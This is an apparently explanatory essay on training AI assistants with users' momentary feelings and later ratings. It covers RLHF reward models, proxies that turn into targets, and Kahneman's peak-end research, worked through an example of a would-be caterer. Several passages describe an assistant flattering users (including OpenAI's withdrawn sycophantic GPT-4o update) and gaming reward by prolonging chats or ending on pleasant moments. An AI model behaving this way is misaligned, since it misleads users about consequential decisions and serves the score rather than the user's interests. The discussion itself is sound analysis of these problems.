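# Momentary feelings and after-the-fact ratings as training signals for AI assistants

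## What is being measured, and how feedback trains an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write by predicting one fragment of text after another. Developers first train them on a very large collection of documents, then adjust them to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people find useful. Much of that adjustment relies on feedback. People compare two replies, tap a thumbs-up button or fill in a survey, and developers can also try to infer from a conversation how the user feels during it. These signals are easy to collect in large quantities. It is much harder to find out whether the assistant served the user by the user's own considered judgement, so developers use the feedback instead.

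### The job-or-business case

Suppose a woman with a secure salaried job asks an assistant whether to leave it and start a catering business. She has six months of savings and a written plan. One assistant comforts and encourages her, saying that the job is clearly wearing her down, the plan shows initiative, and she will regret not trying. Another points out that her plan relies on being paid on the day of each event, but the companies she hopes to serve pay two or three months later, so her savings could run out first.

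She puts the question to both. She feels hopeful during the first conversation, and deflated and rather annoyed during the second. At the end she rates the two about equally, crediting the first for kindness and the second for catching the mistake. She stays in her job. Three months later she hears that a similar firm nearby has closed because it ran out of cash, and she now rates the critical reply far above the encouraging one. Yet if she knew all the facts, she might prefer neither. A modest overdraft would have covered the gap in payments, and the business would have suited her, so on calm reflection she would have wanted a reply that pointed out the flaw and suggested a way to fix it.

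Her hope and her deflation are *momentary affect*, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, whether she reports it or someone infers it at the time. The scores she gives later are *retrospective ratings*, which evaluate an experience after it happens and range from a tap on a button to a survey weeks later. An *immediate rating* comes at the end of a reply or conversation, before she knows what will follow from it. A *delayed rating* comes after she has acted and seen at least some of the consequences. *Reflective endorsement* is the judgement she would make of an outcome or an influence if she were informed, calm and free of manipulation. Those conditions seldom hold, so nobody can collect this judgement the way they collect a rating.

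*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, makes those conditions more specific. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. An assistant could fail the caterer in any of these ways: it could leave her with a false belief about when clients pay, talk her into despising security when she in fact values it, or draft a resignation letter that she sends before she has made up her mind.

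Encouragement may still be the right answer in this case. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where people stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin. The site logged 2,186 usable tosses about quitting a job and 893 about starting a business. Because the coin's advice was random, Levitt could compare groups that differed, on average, only in the advice they got. On important decisions, people whose toss favored change were more likely to make the change and were happier six months later.

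The measured benefit also depended on the length of the delay. In the working-paper version of *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) estimated the effect of making a change across all the decisions he could compare. It was close to zero at two months and almost half a point on a ten-point happiness scale at six. A rating collected at three months might therefore have missed most of the benefit. The result is evidence against treating caution as the safe default, but we can infer little from it about someone whose plan is flawed. The participants were mostly young, male, well educated and undecided enough to consult a coin, and the number of follow-up surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six.

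### Three views of what is good for her

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers usually group theories of wellbeing into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* does. Which family one accepts affects which measurement one would trust.

Hedonists, who hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, would favour momentary affect, and Dolan and Metcalfe (2012), in *Measuring Subjective Wellbeing*, match measures of experience to this view. But a hedonist wants the balance over the whole relevant period. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham weighed pleasures by their duration as well as their intensity, so a pleasant twenty minutes with the encouraging assistant would count for little against three months of lying awake over unpaid invoices.

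Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Mistakenly believing that her business is sound does not satisfy her desire for a sound business. Economists who hold this view use people's choices as the measure. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) explains that if only desires about the shape of one's life count, the natural measure is life satisfaction, a person's overall verdict on how her life is going. On these theories, a delayed rating from the caterer is more useful than an immediate one, because by then she knows more about whether she got what she wanted. Versions that count only informed desires support using reflective endorsement as the measure.

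According to objective-list theories, some things make a life better even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. The usual examples are knowledge, friendship and health. A defender of such a theory would check whether the woman is solvent, is well and understands her finances before asking for her rating. Learning about the flaw in her plan could count as a gain even if it spoiled her evening.

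Every family of theories treats a score at the end of a chat as at most evidence of how well a life is going, though it may be decent evidence. The Happier Lives Institute points out that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. But the measures still give different results often enough to matter. Dolan and Metcalfe cite an analysis of a British household survey that scored the same people by objective measures, by preference satisfaction and by their own reports. The results for parents, long-distance commuters and people with degrees changed dramatically depending on the measure.

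### How RLHF works

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model to produce replies that people rate or rank highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The developer first fine-tunes the model to imitate good replies that people have written. Such replies are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is no single correct version to copy. Most people find it much easier to say which of two replies is better.

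Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two replies and marks the one they prefer. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. The preferred reply suggests apologizing, explaining the delay and proposing a new date, while the other suggests just claiming to have been busy. The annotator chooses before the student has answered the professor, so this is an immediate rating, and it often comes from someone other than the person with the problem. Developers can also collect ratings of single replies, such as a thumbs-up from a user.

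Next the developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that predicts this feedback. It is typically a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

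If the encouraging reply to the caterer scores 1.5 and the critical reply scores 0.5, then exp(1.5) is about 4.48, exp(0.5) is about 1.65, and the formula gives 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of two points would give 88%. One way to derive the formula is to assume that each person perceives each reply's score plus random noise and picks the reply that looks better.

To fit the model, the developer starts with the annotators' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 of 100 annotators pick the encouraging reply, scores about one point apart fit best. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability at 73%. A high score therefore means only that annotators would probably choose the reply over lower-scoring replies to the same prompt, not that the reply is good for the user. The basic formula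 also doesn't account for how strongly anyone preferred a reply, or why. A slight preference for the warmer tone and a firm judgement that the advice is sound each count as one choice.

In the last stage the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to itself this process could carry the assistant a long way from sensible language in pursuit of points, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is

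average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a simple form, which Zeng and colleagues derive: multiply each reply's starting probability by exp(r/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

For example, suppose the starting model produces each of the caterer's two replies half the time. With τ at 1, training makes the encouraging reply appear 73% of the time, the same as the share of annotators who liked it. With τ at 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with τ at 0.2 it is over 99%. A weak penalty therefore leads the assistant to give the encouraging reply almost every time, even though about a quarter of the annotators did not share that preference.

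RLHF is now only one part of how assistants are trained. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes a model on ideal replies from people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. Sharma and colleagues also report that developers often generate training data from written specifications or constitutions, though human feedback remains central.

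Feedback can also come from another model. In Constitutional AI, an influential early version of this approach, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles, and the developer fine-tunes it on the revisions. An AI evaluator then chooses between pairs of replies, and its choices replace the annotators' comparisons. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the answer instead of relying on opinions. No such program exists for questions like whether to leave a job, so the reward still has to come from somebody's judgement or an AI system's prediction of it.

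### Proxies, and what happens when one becomes a target

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one they care about. Training an assistant involves several. The reward model's score stands in for what people would say about a reply, which in turn stands in for what they would endorse on reflection. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a set of reasoning models, fits a reward model to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and describes its score as "a proxy metric" for the quality of a response. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people seek help with their lives, their immediate satisfaction is an "incomplete and sometimes misleading proxy" for what is valuable. For example, a smoker can enjoy a cigarette but despise the habit, and an athlete can be glad of a hard training session even while feeling awful.

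An imperfect proxy can still describe people well. If users who get clear and accurate answers tend to give higher ratings, a company can use average ratings to judge roughly which of two existing assistants is more useful. Many individual ratings will be wrong, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

Errors in a proxy stop cancelling out once the proxy becomes a target. Suppose ten possible replies are equally valuable to the user, and the reward model scores nine of them correctly but overrates the tenth by two points. The average error is a fifth of a point, which would matter little to a researcher describing the set. But training for the highest score selects the overrated reply, where the error is the full two points. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that accuracy on average is no protection, because optimisation leads to the places where the score and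 the true value differ most.

Training also changes the replies being measured. The reward model learned from replies that an earlier version of the assistant wrote. Perhaps the warm replies were mostly careful too, so warmth was a fair sign of quality. The newly trained assistant can write replies that are much warmer than any the annotators saw but no more careful, and the reward model's accuracy on the old replies doesn't show that it is accurate on these.

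Developers rarely train on the outcomes themselves, though that would be the obvious remedy. Anderson and colleagues explain that the outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, whereas training needs frequent scores, so it drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. If anyone asks the caterer for a rating after three months, she gives a single number for a conversation of many replies, and by then her clients, her bank and luck have also affected that number.

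## Measuring how a person feels in the moment

If the caterer is asked every few minutes how she feels while she chats, each answer concerns only that moment, which avoids the problem with a three-month rating. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues worked out how to combine such answers into a measure of a whole episode, and what conditions must hold for that measure to be meaningful.

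*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Bentham used the word for pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it for the weight an outcome carries in someone's decisions, which they infer from choices. The paper illustrates the difference with a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him when he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he has no preference between the toasters. An economist watching his choices would conclude that the two are equally good, even though using one of them hurts him.

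The theory is built on *moment utility*, which Kahneman and Riis define in *Living, and thinking about it* as the true answer to the question "how good or bad is your experience now?" The total utility of an episode is the sum of its moments, each weighted by how long it lasts. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) calls the average of moment utility over a period "objective happiness". The reports are subjective, but the rule for combining them is objective and doesn't rely on memory. Excluding memory matters because people looking back tend to judge an episode by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern known as the peak-end rule.

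### Adding up two conversations

Suppose the caterer talks with each assistant for half an hour and reports her feelings every five minutes on a scale from -5 to +5, where 0 is neither good nor bad. With the comforting assistant she reports 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 16. With the frank one she reports 1, then -3 when she learns about the late payments, then -1, 1, 3 and 4 as she reworks her figures. These add up to 5.

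If the comforting conversation continues for another half hour of small talk, which she rates at 1 each time, its total rises to 22, although every added report is lower than any she gave before. Kahneman and colleagues prove that, under the theory, adding a period of positive feeling never lowers the total. An assistant scored on summed feeling could therefore do well just by keeping people talking.

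Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the measurement of subjective well-being*, propose the U-index, the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. Its advantage is that it can be calculated without knowing how much worse a rating of -3 is than a rating of -1.

| Conversation | Total | Average | Share of reports below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting, 30 minutes | 16 | 2.67 | 0% |
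| Comforting, 60 minutes | 22 | 1.83 | 0% |
| Frank, 30 minutes | 5 | 0.83 | 33% |
| Frank, stopped after the first report | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

With an average, the extra small talk counts against the comforting assistant. But an average can reward an assistant for stopping while the user is still content, as the last row shows. If the frank assistant had stopped after five minutes, before mentioning the payments, it would have scored 1.00 instead of 0.83. The U-index has the same weakness, and small talk can dilute it as well. Six more reports of 1 at the end of the frank conversation would cut the unpleasant share from 33% to 17%.

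Much of the trouble with the total is that it covers only the conversation. Kahneman and Riis are interested in how people spend their time, which they call the ultimate finite resource of life. If the caterer would otherwise have spent that second half hour cooking with a friend, at a steady 2, she would have collected 12 points instead of 6. The small talk therefore adds 6 points to the conversation's total but leaves her evening's total 6 points lower than it would have been. Adding up the whole evening would reveal the loss, but a developer usually has data only on the conversation.

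### What the sum takes for granted

The total depends heavily on where the scale's zero lies. Suppose the caterer rates her feelings one point too high, writing 1 when she feels neutral. To correct for this, we subtract one from every report. The comforting conversation then totals 10 whether it lasts thirty minutes or sixty, so the small talk that seemed to add six points adds nothing. The frank conversation falls from 5 to -1, so it now looks mildly bad instead of mildly good. The gap between the two half-hour averages doesn't change, because both fall by one point.

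Kahneman and colleagues think people can identify the neutral point well enough, and they compare it with temperature. If someone puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water at different temperatures, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. People can recognise the neutral experience even though different stimuli can produce it.

Reports must also mean the same thing throughout, so that a 3 at the start of a conversation is as good as a 3 at the end. Simple addition needs equal steps too, with the move from 1 to 2 worth as much as the move from 3 to 4. Kahneman and colleagues show how far one can get without equal steps. They assume that a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged, that feeling better at any moment never lowers the total, and that replacing part of an episode with a better part always improves the whole. From these assumptions they derive

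total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the feeling reported at time t, and v is some rescaling of the reports that never reverses their order and keeps zero at zero. (Strictly, the formula ranks episodes from better to worse.) The proof establishes that such a rescaling exists, but someone still has to find out which one is right.

Often the choice makes no difference. If one conversation has more time at or above every level of feeling, it scores higher under any rescaling. The choice does matter for the caterer's two conversations, because the frank one contains a 4 and the comforting one never gets above 3. If a 4 were worth 20 and the other reports kept their face value, the frank conversation would score higher, by 21 to 16. That rescaling is far-fetched, but we can't rule it out using reports that only rank moments from worse to better.

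The least intuitive assumption is that order doesn't matter. A conversation that went from 4 down to -3 would have the same total as one that climbed from -3 to 4. Kahneman and Riis reply that people confuse the order of events with the order of feelings. A rich lunch just before a tennis match makes the match less enjoyable, but the player's lower reports during the match already include this effect. Similarly, if relief after bad news raised the caterer's rating to 4, the rating already includes that relief. This is a good reply where feelings are concerned, but it won't persuade people who care about the shape of a life as well as its contents. They think, as Daniel Haybron describes the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011), that a happy ending counts for more than a happy middle.

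A single number may also fail to capture how a person feels. The caterer may be worried about money, grateful for the warning and hungry, all at once. Kahneman and Riis concede that people untrained in introspection may be unable to weigh such feelings together. They suggest asking instead whether the person wants the present situation to continue or is impatient for it to end. But wanting a situation to continue differs from feeling good. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova points out in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* (2005) that someone may find a drug's high pleasant and still wish to escape it. Conversely, the caterer at -3 might feel awful but want very much to hear the rest.

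### Asking people how they feel

The most direct method is experience sampling, in which a phone or hand-held computer prompts people at intervals during the day to report what they are doing and how they feel. It relies little on memory, but it interrupts participants several times a day, and some of them don't answer.

In *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model*, Ahmadi, Shi and Banad (2026) reanalyse one such study, which sent students at Leiden University four prompts a day for two weeks in March 2020. The questions asked about the previous three hours, so even these reports relied a little on memory. Of the 4,372 scheduled records from 79 students, 424, or about one in ten, contain no answers. Ahmadi and colleagues built a system that chooses which questions to ask and how long to wait before the next prompt, hoping to learn as much while asking less. They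 could test it only on prompts that students had answered, and they note that such data cannot show how a new schedule would affect the number of missed prompts.

Missing one prompt in ten does little harm if people miss them at random, but it does a lot if they skip the prompts that arrive when they are upset. Suppose the caterer ignores the two prompts to which she would have answered -3 and -1. Her remaining reports from the frank conversation are 1, 1, 3 and 4, which average 2.25, compared with 0.83 for the full set. The conversation now looks nearly as pleasant as the comforting one. Filling the gaps with her usual score would not help, because she felt worse than usual at those times.

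The day reconstruction method avoids interrupting people by waiting until the next day to ask how they felt. Respondents first divide the previous day into episodes, as if writing a short diary, because people recall feelings more accurately after recalling a specific, recent episode. For each episode, they record when it began and ended, what they were doing, where they were, who they were with, and how they felt on several scales from 0 to 6. Researchers use these answers to estimate momentary feelings, although the answers are retrospective ratings.

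Kahneman and Riis describe a study that used the method with 1,018 working women in Texas. Average enjoyment was 4.68 when the women were socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when doing nothing except dealing with their boss. The overall distribution of feelings and their rise and fall over the day matched earlier results from experience sampling. This is good evidence that the method works for groups, but matching averages do not show that any one woman remembered her day correctly.

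In the same study, the women's feelings on the day correlated at 0.38 with their judgements of their lives in general, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but reported slightly better moods.

Asking people how they feel may also change how they feel. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, notes that repeated prompts could irritate people or interrupt an activity they were enjoying, and that laziness could lead to careless answers. Kahneman and colleagues cite three laboratory and hospital studies in which reporting feelings during an episode had little or no effect on how people rated it afterwards. That is reassuring about the later ratings, but it doesn't show whether reporting changed the feelings at the time.

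Recent experiments suggest that asking people about their feelings has at least some effect on how they understand them. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) includes four experiments with 1,806 people in the United States. Participants predicted how they would feel and then reported how they did feel, and with repetition their predictions came closer to their reports. People who had practised the task without being asked about their feelings did not show the same improvement. A user whose assistant keeps asking how she feels might similarly get better at predicting her reactions, which would make it hard to compare her with someone who was never asked.

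People use rating scales differently, which causes problems when researchers compare one person with another. Haybron compares self-reports to a batch of bad thermometers, which can show that Minnesota is colder than Florida while giving the wrong temperature for both. The comparison between states fails if all the thermometers in one state read low. Self-reports from some countries may be skewed in a similar way. Kahneman and Riis found that, across 18 rich Western countries, average self-reported health had no correlation with adult life expectancy (-0.03). The French described themselves as much less healthy than Americans did but lived three years longer.

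Momentary reports may suffer less from this. In a study that Kahneman and Riis cite, Japanese-American students rated their wellbeing lower than white American students did when looking back, but the two groups' reports in the moment were the same. Comparing a person's ratings only with her own removes much of the remaining problem, because if the caterer scores everything a point too high, she does so for both assistants.

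### Inferring how they feel

Asking people how they feel every five minutes would spoil most conversations, so developers who want to measure the momentary feelings of millions of users have to infer them from users' words, voices, faces or bodies. Some developers already use inferred sentiment as a training reward. The European Union prohibits some uses of emotion inference at work and in schools.

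Outside observers can judge momentary feelings well when conditions are favourable. Kahneman and colleagues report a hospital study in which an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute during a colonoscopy, while the patients gave no ratings. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates for each patient correlated at 0.71 with the patient's own rating afterwards. But the observer was in the room, watching for a single strong sensation that the patients had little reason to hide. In a conversation about a catering business, the feelings are subtler and the signs of them are much weaker.

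Facial expressions are limited evidence of what a person feels. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, and found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Expressions also vary with culture and situation. Software that detects scowls perfectly could therefore still be wrong about whether someone is angry. In *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled studies that had recorded both emotions and faces, and found that the expected expression accompanied the emotion in only a minority of cases.

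Words have similar problems. For *The Language of Well-Being* (2020), Sun, Schwartz and colleagues asked 185 people to wear a recorder for a week and report their feelings four times a day. The researchers used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative emotion words in the recorded speech. The counts had no significant association with how the speakers said they felt. A modern language model uses context and should do better than a word count, but it also has to be checked against reports from the people who wrote the words. Many published accuracy figures instead measure how well a system matches labels that other people gave to a text, a recording or an actor's performance. If the caterer types "ok, thanks" after hearing about the payments, ten annotators might all label her content, and a system that gave the same label would count as accurate even if she were furious.

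Bodily signals are useful because people can't easily fake them or distort them through local habits of speech. But heart rate and sweating rise with both excitement and fear, so they are better measures of how aroused someone is than of whether she feels good or bad. Kahneman and Riis favoured measuring the difference in electrical activity between the left and right front of the brain, which they hoped could correct for national differences in how people answer questions. Researchers validate any such measure by comparing it with what people report, so when the two later disagree, it is hard to justify always trusting the measure over the report.

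### Grief, hard lessons and the experience machine

Even with a perfect instrument, the sum of a person's feelings might not be the right thing for an assistant to raise. For example, a widower might talk to an assistant a month after his wife's funeral. One assistant keeps him amused with quizzes, and he stays around 2, while another asks about his wife, and he spends twenty minutes at -3 or below. The quizzes score much higher on momentary affect, but he may have wanted to talk about her, and may think that feeling cheerful that evening would have been a little grotesque.

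A hedonist, who counts the whole period, will reply that talking about his wife may make the following months easier for the man. That may often be true, but only if the distraction eventually stops working. Haybron describes a deeply distressed person who keeps so busy that her experience is mostly pleasant, though she breaks down in tears in the odd quiet moment. A hedonist may have to call her happy. Haybron also sets out a rival view, the emotional state theory, which defines happiness as a person's whole emotional condition, including moods and dispositions she isn't feeling at the time. By that standard, she is unhappy.

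The theory also leaves out pleasures that don't affect a person's emotional condition, like the taste of a cracker. Rossi (2018) disagrees, arguing that sensory pleasures are similar enough to emotions to count. The difference matters for measurement mainly when small pleasures add up. An assistant that told a mild joke every five minutes would steadily raise the user's summed feeling, but under the emotional state theory the user might be no happier.

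A hedonist can more easily explain the value of a demanding lesson. Suppose a student spends half an hour on statistics, and each of the six five-minute stretches rates -1, for a total of -6. If understanding the material makes ten later stretches one point better than they would have been, she gains four points overall. Kahneman and Riis treat important events the same way. They give the moment of graduating from college no special weight, but they count the moments people spend looking forward to it and remembering it, and the moments in which they live differently because of it.

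Alexandrova's example of a mountaineer is hard to treat this way. Looking back on a long, gruelling expedition, the mountaineer decides that it was as good as life gets. That judgement may come much more from a love of mountains than from how pleasant the trip was or the memories are.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the general objection in 1974 with a thought experiment that Crisp discusses. In it, a machine can give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have reason not to plug in, because we want to do things, be a certain kind of person and be in contact with reality, not only have the experience of these.

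Crisp compares two lives. One woman writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and enjoys it all. Another is connected to an experience machine from birth and has exactly the same experiences. Hedonism implies that their lives go equally well for them, and Crisp admits that most people will recoil from this. He offers several replies on the hedonist's behalf. Achievement and understanding are usually enjoyable, so it is easy to mistake the value of the enjoyment for the value of the achievement. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so valuing achievement for its own sake may be good policy even if pleasure is all that matters. And our high regard for achievement may come from the esteem that early human groups gave to successful hunters, which would be a reason to trust it less.

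Crisp then adds a third woman, who writes the same novel and makes the same discoveries but takes no pleasure in anything. It is hard to believe that her life is going well for her. This is Crisp's best case, but it isn't enough to establish hedonism. It suggests that a life without enjoyment is missing something essential, and someone who refuses the machine can accept that. Crisp claims only that hedonism is a reasonable view.

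The same issue arises in ordinary life, without the machine. Alexandrova borrows an example from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, in which a woman lives contentedly with a partner who is secretly using her. When she finds out, she may say that she was happy but not doing well, or that she was never really happy. The caterer who believes her business is sound because an assistant told her so is in a similar position. Her reports of 3 are sincere, and the instrument recorded them correctly.

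Alexandrova's main objection is that the method assumes every moment's report already contains all the relevant information. Someone who feels elated at a rival's failure may later be ashamed and decide that this wasn't happiness. Kahneman could answer that the shame is itself unpleasant and will lower the total when it comes. Alexandrova replies that the person now judges the earlier period differently, and adding a few bad moments later does not record that judgement. She argues that anyone who prefers self-reports because people are the best judges of their own lives has no good reason to stop them from changing their minds.

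Kahneman moved partway towards her position. In 1999 he held that policy should aim to raise objective happiness, not satisfaction. In his later chapter with Riis, he wrote that people's evaluations of their lives are more than flawed indicators of how they feel, because people care deeply about the story of their lives. The 1997 paper had already limited its analysis to situations in which "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant standard.

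Alexandrova thinks this judgement has to be made case by case, and partly by the person concerned. For a painful medical procedure, momentary feeling may be nearly all that matters. In a court it matters much less than fairness. When a government decides whether disabled people need more social workers, feeling matters alongside dignity and autonomy, and she suggests showing people the record of their feelings and letting them revise it. Conversations with an assistant vary just as much. Someone who wants company on a dull train journey could reasonably judge the chat by her mood, but the caterer could not reasonably do so with six months of savings at stake.

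## Ratings given after the experience

Developers usually ask for feedback after a reply or a conversation is over, so the user has to judge all of it in one answer. Kahneman called a person's overall evaluation of a past episode its *remembered utility*. Experiments since the early 1990s show that people don't form this evaluation by adding up their feelings at each moment, which is the method used in the theory of moment utility. If they did, one question at the end could replace all the prompts along the way.

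### The founding experiments

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early experiment in which participants read discomfort ratings from 0 to 10. Someone had supposedly given these ratings every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19 and lowers the average only from 5 to 4.75. It lowers the midpoint between the worst and last ratings more sharply, from 8 to 6.

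The peak-end rule explains this result if people roughly average the two moments. The rule also implies *duration neglect*, meaning that an episode's length has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. In the experiment with the ratings, the worst and last moments together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements, and adding the length explained only 3% more.

Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand went through the same 60 seconds, then stayed in for 30 more while hidden pumps warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant. Pain is very sensitive to temperature in this range. The students turned a dial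 to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds, discomfort was almost the same in the two trials (8.44 and 8.34). Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, it fell by 2.65 points on average.

The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long one, although the short one would have meant less pain. Among the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose the long one, compared with 5 of the 11 who had felt little or no relief. We would expect this difference if the final moments drove the choice.

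Seventeen of the students correctly remembered that the long trial had lasted longer, so the group had not simply lost track of time. The students' choices correlated strongly with their memories of overall discomfort (0.80) and only weakly with their judgements of length (0.16). In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so reporting discomfort had not produced the effect.

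Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Patients remembered more total pain if the worst moment had been more intense or if the last three minutes had hurt more. They did not remember long procedures as particularly bad. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, and doctors and nurses who judged discomfort without seeing the patients' ratings also neglected duration.

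These hospital results are correlations, and patients whose procedures ended badly may have differed in other ways. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which hurts less than the earlier stages. The patients did not know which group they were in. Those given the extra time reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the whole procedure slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-centimetre scale).

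There is only weak evidence for the claim, common in popular accounts, that these patients were far more likely to come back for another colonoscopy. Over a typical follow-up of about five years, 53% of them returned, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for each patient's history, reason for the procedure and findings.

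### How general the rule is

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results from many settings. The peak and the end together correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations, accounting for about a third of the variation. The first moment, the least intense moment and the trend over time were weaker predictors, and duration had essentially no effect.

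But the average of all moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. The same was true in the colonoscopy trial, where average pain correlated with later ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment and 0.33 for the final minutes. So there is strong evidence that people neglect duration, but less clear evidence that they give special weight to peaks and endings. It is hard to tell whether ratings reflect the average or the peak and end, because episodes with good peaks and endings usually have good averages.

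In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of average happiness from that of peaks and endings. They asked 1,889 people four or five times a day for four weeks how happy they felt, and then asked them to judge their happiness overall. On the question of whether they felt happy in general, the average of their daily reports accounted for 45.7% of the variation in answers. Adding the happiest moment and the last moment raised this to 48.1%, so peaks and endings had a small effect of their own.

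The peak-end rule works best for short, intense episodes that people judge soon afterwards. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews research finding that people's average feeling over a whole day best predicts how they rate it later, and that they largely ignore how the day ended. It also describes evidence that the influence of peaks and endings fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, as people come to rely on general knowledge of what happened. People also pay more attention to duration when they know how long something, such as a commute, normally takes.

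A conversation with an assistant is short but seldom as intense as holding a hand in cold water. Hard mental work may be the closest comparison, and *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how much discomfort people remembered from it. More directly, in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), people scored a chatbot's replies one at a time and then the whole conversation, and the scores for later replies were more closely related to the final one. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found something similar for systems that help people complete a task: a successful suggestion in the final turn mattered more to overall satisfaction than an earlier one. When someone is looking for a restaurant, the final turn is often where they learn whether they have found one, so its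 greater influence needn't reflect a failure of memory.

### The caterer's two conversations again

The peak-end rule can reverse a ranking based on summed feeling. The caterer's reports from the comforting conversation peaked and ended at 3, so its peak-end score is 3. Her reports from the frank conversation fell to -3 and then rose to 4, which was both the most intense moment and the last, so its score is 4.

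| Conversation | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting, 30 minutes | 16 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Comforting, 60 minutes | 22 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Frank, 30 minutes | 5 | 0.83 | 4 |
| Frank, stopped after the bad news | -2 | -1.00 | -3 |

The extra half hour of small talk lowers the comforting conversation's peak-end score to 2, because the last moment is now a 1. A developer who trained on such scores would be rewarding the assistant for ending conversations at a pleasant moment and for avoiding endings right after bad news, not for keeping people talking.

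The reversal is fragile because it depends on how bad the news about late payments felt. If the news had felt like a -5, it would have been her most intense moment, and averaging it with the final 4 would give -0.5. Her conversation swung from bad to good, whereas the cold water and the colonoscopy were unpleasant throughout, so those experiments don't help much in deciding which of her moments should count as the peak. Across many episodes, the peak-end rule and a plain average predict later ratings about equally well, but here the average favours the comforting assistant by a wide margin and the peak-end score favours the frank one.

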